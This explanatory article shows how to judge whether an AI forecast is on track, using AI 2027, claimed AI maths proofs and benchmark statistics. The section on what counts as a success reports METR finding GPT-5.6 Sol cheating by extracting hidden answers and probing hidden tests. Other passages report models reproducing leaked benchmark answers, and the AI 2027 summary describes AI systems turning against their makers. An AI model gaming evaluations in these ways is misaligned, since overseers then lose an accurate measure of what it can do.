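# How to judge whether a forecast is on track when part of the predicted event comes early and public release is still ahead

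## What does it mean for a forecast to be on track?

A forecast is a claim about the future that later events can confirm or contradict. Weather services and central banks make forecasts routinely, and a small group of researchers now forecasts when artificial intelligence systems will reach some level of skill, how much money companies will earn from them, and when the public will be able to use them. Once the deadline has passed, judging a forecast mostly means looking up what happened. Judging it before the deadline is harder, particularly when the forecast combines several events and only some of them have happened. People then ask whether the forecast is "on track", which can mean at least three different things.

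### The forms a forecast can take

The simplest kind of forecast is a point forecast, which gives one value or one date with no indication of how sure the forecaster is. Point forecasts about AI often concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it solves. In early 2025, one group of forecasters predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year on SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to repair real software faults. The best score turned out to be 74.5%, according to the group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). The forecast missed, but the 85% figure alone does not show whether the forecasters would have found 74.5% mildly surprising or almost unthinkable, so it is unclear how much the miss should count against them.

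A probability distribution fills this gap. For a question of timing, the forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates, "never" among them. Here is an invented distribution for some event, as a forecaster might see it at the start of 2025:

| Year of arrival | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 35% |
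| Running total | 2% | 12% | 32% | 47% | 57% | 65% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, which falls in 2029, two years after the mode. The median is later because the distribution is skewed, since the event could happen decades from now but can't happen before today.

Every forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether it came true. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. To put a probability on this prediction, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first had to define the term precisely enough for events to prove the prediction true or false. Its estimate of around 6% applies to that definition, and a looser one might have led to a higher estimate. Redwood also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate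 predictions, since without them outsiders have little to check before the deadline.

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how events will unfold, and it contains many linked intermediate predictions. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025 as the team's "best guess" about the arrival of superhuman AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style. The nonprofit AI Futures Project describes the scenario on its *About Us* page as its first major release. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

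The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Through 2025 and 2026 its AI agents get better, especially at writing code. In early 2027 they come close to automating coding entirely, and China steals the leading model. During the rest of the year, AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, until they far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. After signs that the systems are working against their makers, a committee of officials and company staff must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and by 2030 the systems have killed almost everyone. In the other the company slows down a little and humanity keeps control.

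All of this is unlikely to happen as written. If a story contains 20 linked predictions and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 1%. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an interview podcast on AI risk, that vague statements are more likely to be true but detail gives readers something definite to dispute. He said the team tried to write what it thought most likely on large points, such as timing and government involvement, but had to choose something for the small ones. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems adopt in the story.

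Lifland also pointed out that a story built by always choosing the most likely next step can be unlikely as a whole, because it leaves out extraordinary events. Suppose there is a 3% chance of such an event each month. In any single month, the most likely outcome is that none happens, so a story built this way will never include one. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one is about 52%.

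### Pace, probability and rank

The three meanings of "on track" are easiest to see in an example outside AI. On 1 January, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a crew will finish a 12-kilometre road by 31 December, and schedules one kilometre a month. By 30 June, the crew has laid five kilometres instead of the scheduled six. On 1 July, a second paving machine arrives and doubles the crew's speed.

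A forecast is on pace if progress is as fast as the forecaster predicted. Over the first half of the year, the crew moved at five sixths of the scheduled speed, a pace multiplier of 0.83, where 1 means exactly on schedule.

The outcome is more probable than it was in January. At double speed, the crew will cover the remaining seven kilometres in a little over four months and reach the end of the road in early November. Allowing for breakdowns and bad weather, the forecaster might now say 85%.

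Whether the forecast is doing better than its rivals depends on who else made one. Suppose another forecaster gave 90% in January. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a lower score is better. With the chance of completion now at 85%, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.19 and the rival's is 0.13. The road is behind schedule but more likely than before to be ready in time, and the forecaster who drew up the schedule can expect to score worse than the rival. Conversely, a crew that had laid seven kilometres by June and then struck rock would be ahead of schedule with a falling chance of finishing.

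An open forecast is on track when the evidence so far leaves it at least as probable as it was when the forecaster made it. "On track" is best kept for probability because that matters most to someone who has to act on a forecast. Pace and rank are worth measuring under their own names. Being on track depends on how the probability has changed, so a forecast that has gone from 6% to 8% is on track though still unlikely, and one that has dropped from 95% to 85% is off track.

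AI 2027 shows the same separation. In February 2026 the team behind the scenario estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Progress had been slower than the scenario predicted, but an early date looked more probable than it had in January. Because that comparison is with January 2026 and the scenario dates from April 2025, it does not settle whether the scenario was on track.

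Any judgement of pace also has to specify what is being measured. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put reality at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on one measure, the degree to which AI speeds up AI progress, provided that an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR is right. But that same month the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. These claims concern different quantities, so all of them could be true.

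A forecast can be ranked only against rival forecasts that people have committed to. Alexander said he hoped the scenario would prompt readers to write their own, and some did. *My AI Predictions for 2027* calls the scenario "way off" and offers a competing list for the end of 2027, published because being right would not count unless the predictions were public. Even so, a new result may do little to show which of two rival forecasts is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, observes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to expect faster gains on benchmarks, but that this need not be so. A forecaster may expect human-level AI later because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that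 such AI is decades away. If both men expected a high benchmark score, that score doesn't favour either of them.

### Why 2027 was the mode and not the median

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's opening page explaining that 2027, the year in the title, was their most likely year (the mode) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group uses AGI to mean AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

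The mismatch arose during drafting. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began in early 2024, but it had slipped to 2028 by publication, and moving the whole story would have been a lot of work. *Introducing AI 2027*, which Alexander posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten on publication day, explains that 2027 stayed because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Lifland later made a slightly weaker claim to AXRP, that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one.

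In the invented table above, the running total is 32% by the end of 2027, so the forecaster gave a 68% chance to a miss, meaning that the event would not have arrived by then. A miss would therefore be the more likely result, but it would still count slightly against the forecaster. Suppose a second forecaster gave 90% to arrival by the same date, and so only 10% to a miss. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should, after a miss, trust the first 6.8 times as much as the second (68 divided by 10). A sceptic who had given 95% to a miss would gain on both forecasters, but on the first only by a factor of 1.4 (95 divided by 68).

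When AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model around the turn of 2026, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median settings and reported the difference as a delay. These are different statistics, as AI Futures Project objected, though it admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Comparing medians with medians still shows a sizable delay. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

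In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, drew a stronger conclusion. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he took Kokotajlo's later dates as proof that AGI would not arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. "Postponed" implies a fixed date, which the scenario never set. Kokotajlo had moved his median to about 2030, but that leaves half of the probability on earlier dates, some of them before 2029. The change made an early arrival less likely without ruling it out.

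### An invented case: test T

AI 2027 has too many parts to be a good first example of judging an open forecast, so here is an invented one with only two, a test score and a public release. In January 2026 a forecaster predicts that by 30 June 2027 a company will publicly release a model that scores at least 80% on test T. The test has 50 tasks, so the model must solve at least 40. Public release means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, not just a few chosen partners.

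On 1 December 2026, 211 days before the deadline, a company reports that an internal model, one it uses or tests but has not released, solved 41 of the 50 tasks, or 82%. The forecast requires one task fewer. The company has not said whether or when it will release the model. How much the report should raise the probability depends on how much we can infer from a single score of 41 and how often companies release such models within seven months.

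## Which parts of the predicted event have happened?

The forecast about test T reads like a single event with a single date. But a model that ends up in public hands usually passes several points on the way, each with its own date and evidence. Staff find that the model can do something, and the company announces it. Outsiders check the claim. Chosen customers get access, then everybody does, and later perhaps millions of people use it. On 1 December 2026 the test T case stands like this:

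| Part | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability reached inside the company | Probably yes, on an unknown date | The company's report of 41 tasks out of 50 |
| Result announced | Yes, on 1 December 2026 | The report itself |
| Result independently checked | No | No outsider has had access to the model |
| Restricted release | No | The company has announced none |
| Public release | No, with 211 days left | The company has announced none |
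| Wide use | No | The public has no access yet |

The forecast requires only the ability and the public release. The other rows are interim evidence, meaning anything seen before the deadline that bears on the outcome. An independent check would make the 82% more credible, and a restricted release would suggest that the company was preparing to sell the model. Wide use doesn't affect the verdict, because the forecast would come true even if hardly anyone signed up.

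The events in the table can happen in a different order. Outsiders often can't test a model until they can buy access to it, so their check may follow the release. But the same model has to score 80% and be available to the public. If the company releases a cheaper version in May that solves only 38 of the 50 tasks, the forecast would still be open, because the model that can score 80% would not be the one the public can use. A rival's model could also fulfil the forecast, because the forecast does not name a company.

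### The limit set by the least probable part

Suppose, ignoring rivals, that the months until the deadline could go in 100 equally likely ways, and that the company releases its model to the public in 40 of them. The forecast can come true only in those 40, so its probability is at most 40%, however impressive the score. Suppose also that the model really can reach 80% in 95 of the 100. Even if the five in which it can't are all among the 40 releases, the forecast still comes true in 35. Its probability is therefore between 35% and 40%.

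The probability that A and B both happen is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1. As P(A) approaches 1, both limits approach P(B). Early success in one part can justify raising the probability of the whole forecast, but never above the probability of the part that is still missing. For example, it is inconsistent to give a 40% chance to a release by June and a 70% chance to a forecast that requires it.

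The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants in one version chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging how well each description fitted Linda, which extra detail can improve even though it can't raise the probability.

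Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a congress in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave higher figures. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving a reason for it. A high score may likewise make a product launch easier to imagine, while reasons against a launch, such as running costs or a failed safety test, are harder to think of.

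Critics have objected that some people take "bank teller" in the Linda problem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. That objection applies less to the congress result, because neither group saw the other's question. Tversky and Kahneman also found, with a different problem, that far fewer people made the error when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description. This is a good reason to count imagined futures, as above, instead of comparing percentages.

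### A question with four conditions

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has a long-running question about when "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. A system has to meet four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists in plain language:

- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by its written answers;
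- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test of sentences that take some knowledge of the world to understand;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, using only the picture and the standard controls, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

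One unified system has to do all four, a requirement meant to exclude a combination of specialised programs. According to a copy of the criteria published by Our World in Data (2023), such a system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during a game. A direct demonstration is enough to settle the question and public access is not required, so a company could meet the criteria with an internal model that no outsider ever uses. That model would not fulfil the test T forecast.

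AI programs met rough versions of three conditions between 2018 and 2023. In 2018 Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. In 2019 WinoGrande, which introduced a harder version of the Winograd test, reported 90.1% on the original sentences but only 79.1% on its own. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, but OpenAI did not publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could count the SAT exams in it. A lenient scorer would count three of the four conditions as met, while a strict scorer would count none and would also object that each result came from a different program.

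Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had this argument over *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. One bet against it, citing the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement of a unified system. But the market's own wording required industry experts to agree that someone had achieved weak AGI. Another trader rejected this standard, saying such experts are biased, and asked for a definition that a test could settle. The two traders were arguing about different things, since a system could satisfy the experts without ever playing the game.

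The word "release" is similarly ambiguous. A preview for 500 chosen customers clearly would not fulfil the test T forecast, but an open waiting list is harder to judge because anyone can sign up, though most of those who do can't yet use the model. It is also unclear whether a launch in one country would count, or a public version that refuses some of the tasks on which the internal model earned its score. A forecaster can settle these cases with a sentence or two in advance, before the company launches something and everyone with a stake in the forecast has a reason to prefer one reading.

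### OpenAI's mathematics claims

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced a series of mathematical results from models that the public could not use. The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that it need not, because the fluid's speed in the equations can grow without limit in a finite time.

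The model had the ability a few days before the announcement. OpenAI had been training it since 28 August. On 5 September, about 10,000 copies of it, working together as agents, reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine treated the matter as settled in its headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), while Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that OpenAI had told reporters about the result on a call. OpenAI soon made the paper and the code public, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

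In the formal check, code that runs without errors proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains. Someone also has to check whether the code matches the written paper. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the computer check supports the result but not the proof in the paper.

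Expert acceptance is further off. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, said the problem had "apparently been settled". A day earlier, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said that a major problem "may finally have been resolved". As of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes. The institute's website lists the problem as "Active", a category separate from "Unsolved", according to the Japanese explainer 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026). In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as a newer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

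Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced that newer proof with Claude and announced it on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified both the statement and the proof. The Navier–Stokes claim had no such outside check on the day it was announced. However, no person had yet read the whole Riemann argument.

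The model that solved Navier–Stokes had not been publicly released as of September, when OpenAI described it as internal and still in training. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version during the search, so the model it eventually sells may differ from the one that found the proof. Even after a release, most people could not immediately repeat the work because of the cost. The successful effort produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text in which a model writes, which would cost $1.3 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. A forecast that "the public will be able to use the model that solved Navier–Stokes" could therefore come true well before a forecast that "a member of the public will be able to repeat the result".

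On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the still-unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. Mathematicians have accepted fewer theorems than the 722 manuscripts published. If each manuscript independently had a 99% chance of being correct, about 715 would be correct on average, but the chance that all 722 were correct would be under 0.1%. A forecast that AI would produce hundreds of correct new results would then be on track, but a forecast that every published result would hold up would almost certainly fail.

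OpenAI's next Millennium claim is an example of the conjunction rule within a single problem. To solve the Yang–Mills problem, mathematicians must show both that the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound and that it allows no massless particles (the "mass gap"). On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of soundness only. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members do not claim to understand fully. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, guesses that the mass gap is "pretty far off". If he is right, a full solution is about as unlikely in the near future as a proof of the mass gap, even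 with a near-certain proof of soundness.

### The wording and the spirit

How accurate several forecasts look depends on whether AI has "solved a Millennium problem". In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that this would happen that year, and Astral Codex Ten cites this as an example of them underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls his own estimate of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", though he says official validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take years.

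If "solved" means that a company announces a proof and a computer verifies it, the event happened in September 2026, and both estimates look much too low. If it means that the Clay Institute awards the prize, the deadlines were too early and even 7% was too high. The institute considers a solution only after at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, so a proof announced in September 2026 can't win before September 2028. The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem the institute has recognised as solved, took more than seven years to go from the first online paper to the award. OpenAI has also said it does not intend to claim the prize, so a forecast that depended on the award might never come true, even if every mathematician accepted the proof.

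The original wording should decide the verdict, even when the result feels wrong. The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four statements to prove, and the two about breakdown allow an outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses such a force, so it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one, which may disappoint people who hoped for that answer. (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof of the unforced version on 20 November, but did not release a data file that others need to check it.) A correct proof with a force still fully answers the official problem, so a forecast that refers to that problem has to count it.

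A judge who thinks the wording failed to capture what the question was meant to ask can make a second assessment and label it as one. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* does this for a harder Metaculus question on general AI. Once Metaculus decides that a system has met the conditions, the Manifold question asks whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling that system AGI. Neither answer changes the other. Traders in this small market gave a 76% chance that the conditions would prove too weak. Where the wording doesn't cover a case, such as the open waiting list, the judge has to choose a reading and should explain the choice.

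Suppose that on 30 June 2027 the company's model is available only to 5,000 selected customers, and no rival has released one as good. Then the test T forecast has not come true. The judge may add, in a separate assessment of the forecast's spirit, that the forecaster was right about the ability and wrong about public access. Some scorecards would give partial credit for that, but it wouldn't change the verdict.

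## What can a single benchmark result show?

The company reports a single score on test T, 41 tasks out of 50, which is one more than the forecast requires. But people who name a benchmark in a forecast usually care about the ability it is meant to measure, and a score can be a poor guide to that ability. The model may have been lucky with the tasks, had unusually helpful software around it, or found the answers somewhere. A faulty test can also make the score too low by marking correct work as wrong.

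### Sampling error

Suppose the 50 tasks are a random sample from a very large pool of similar ones. The model's underlying ability is the share of the whole pool that it would solve, and 82% is only an estimate of that share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions in this way. If the model either solves a task or fails it, the standard error, a measure of how far the score typically strays from the underlying share, is

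√(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. For test T this is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 50), or about 5.4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 71% to 93%. The reported score meets the 80% criterion, but the underlying ability may lie below it. A model able to solve only 75% of the pool would still get 40 or more tasks right about a quarter of the time. With a score of 82%, the test would need roughly 1,400 tasks before the bottom of the interval reached 80%.

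The simple formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow when a test is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks for which they knew the true ability. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the truth 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model solves every task, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean there was no uncertainty. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, or a Bayesian calculation. For 41 successes in 50 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 69% to 90%. A Bayesian calculation that treats every ability from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test gives a 58% chance that the underlying ability is at least 80%. Had the model solved 49 tasks, the Wilson interval would start just under 90%, and sampling error would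 hardly affect whether we could conclude that the ability is at least 80%.

These calculations treat each task as a separate draw from the pool. But test writers often make several tasks from one template, text or software project, and a model that fails one of them is likely to fail the others. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and compared one small model's scores on them. The score typically varied by 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates.

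A formula from survey statistics approximates the effect by multiplying the simple standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. If test T had ten sources with five tasks each, the standard error would double to about 10.8 points with the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu estimated for the mathematics templates. It would rise only to 5.8 points with 0.037, his estimate for the software projects in SWE-bench Verified.

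Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent set-ups on SWE-bench Verified. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example from Miller where task difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per task cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds.

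### The software around the model

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores differed because of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and sets its number of attempts. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In the results below, "reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

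| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that the press reported, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six in their column. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

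OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

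OpenAI wants evaluators to use these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that it can compare every company's models under the same conditions. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is good if the forecast is about what customers will be able to do. The Standard harness is more useful for a forecast about which company will lead or how much better the next model will be.

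Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison, which the site had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, rather than nearly thirteen times.

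Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup of the computers running a test can move coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The company's score on test T is only two points above the threshold, so the setup could account for the margin.

### What counts as a success

A percentage score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, rather than measuring the share of games it completes. This is why OpenAI could estimate that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games, even though ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of them. A forecaster who predicted that AI would "match humans on ARC-AGI-3" without giving a number could have meant 48% or 100%.

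A benchmark result depends even more on the scoring rule when the model cheats. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on over a hundred tasks of different lengths. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests.

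| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success overstates what it can do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

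METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and the model's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. This is a sensible way to judge the risks of a new model. However, a forecaster can't use the conclusion as fresh evidence of whether the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it.

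In the test T case, far less cheating would change the answer. If the model found the hidden answers to two of the 41 tasks it passed, and the rules count those as failures, its score falls to 39, or 78%.

### The top of the scale

A test can measure an ability only if its tasks are hard enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's test suite contains few tasks that long. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, now carries a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

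The result still strongly supports a forecast that some model would reach eight hours by May 2026, because even the bottom of the interval is above eight hours. It doesn't settle a forecast of 30 hours, and more runs of the same tasks would help little. For that, METR would need longer tasks and people to attempt them, since it bases most of its task lengths on how long skilled humans take.

A benchmark's maximum score can also hide progress. Two models that solve nearly every task get nearly the same score, even if one is much better at harder work. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter is so close to 100% that the next model can score only slightly higher. Flat scores near 100% are therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

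### Faulty and leaked tasks

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the corrected version addressed errors in 42% of them. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deletions. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. Two of these are public and scores now use only the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points.

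Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The faulty problems had therefore harmed forecasts of a particular score more than forecasts of which model would lead. Someone who had predicted a score of 80% on the old version would have to decide whether 80% on the new one counts, ideally by checking resolution criteria that name a version.

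OpenAI found a different mixture of faults in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs that many forecasts mention. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). For example, some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

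These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If models could solve them only by having seen the answers, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted by mid-2025. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might solve a few without having seen the answers.

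Some models had answers in their training data, because AI companies train on the public software projects that the tasks come from. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter name from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description left out. Leaked answers raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, and nobody can tell from the total score how far the two effects cancel out.

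OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. The technology site The Decoder adds, in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

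Much of the evidence against these benchmarks comes from companies whose models they rank. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders can check the examples OpenAI published from SWE-bench Verified, but a forecaster should still note who built a test, who had access to it and who judged it faulty.

### From a score to ordinary work

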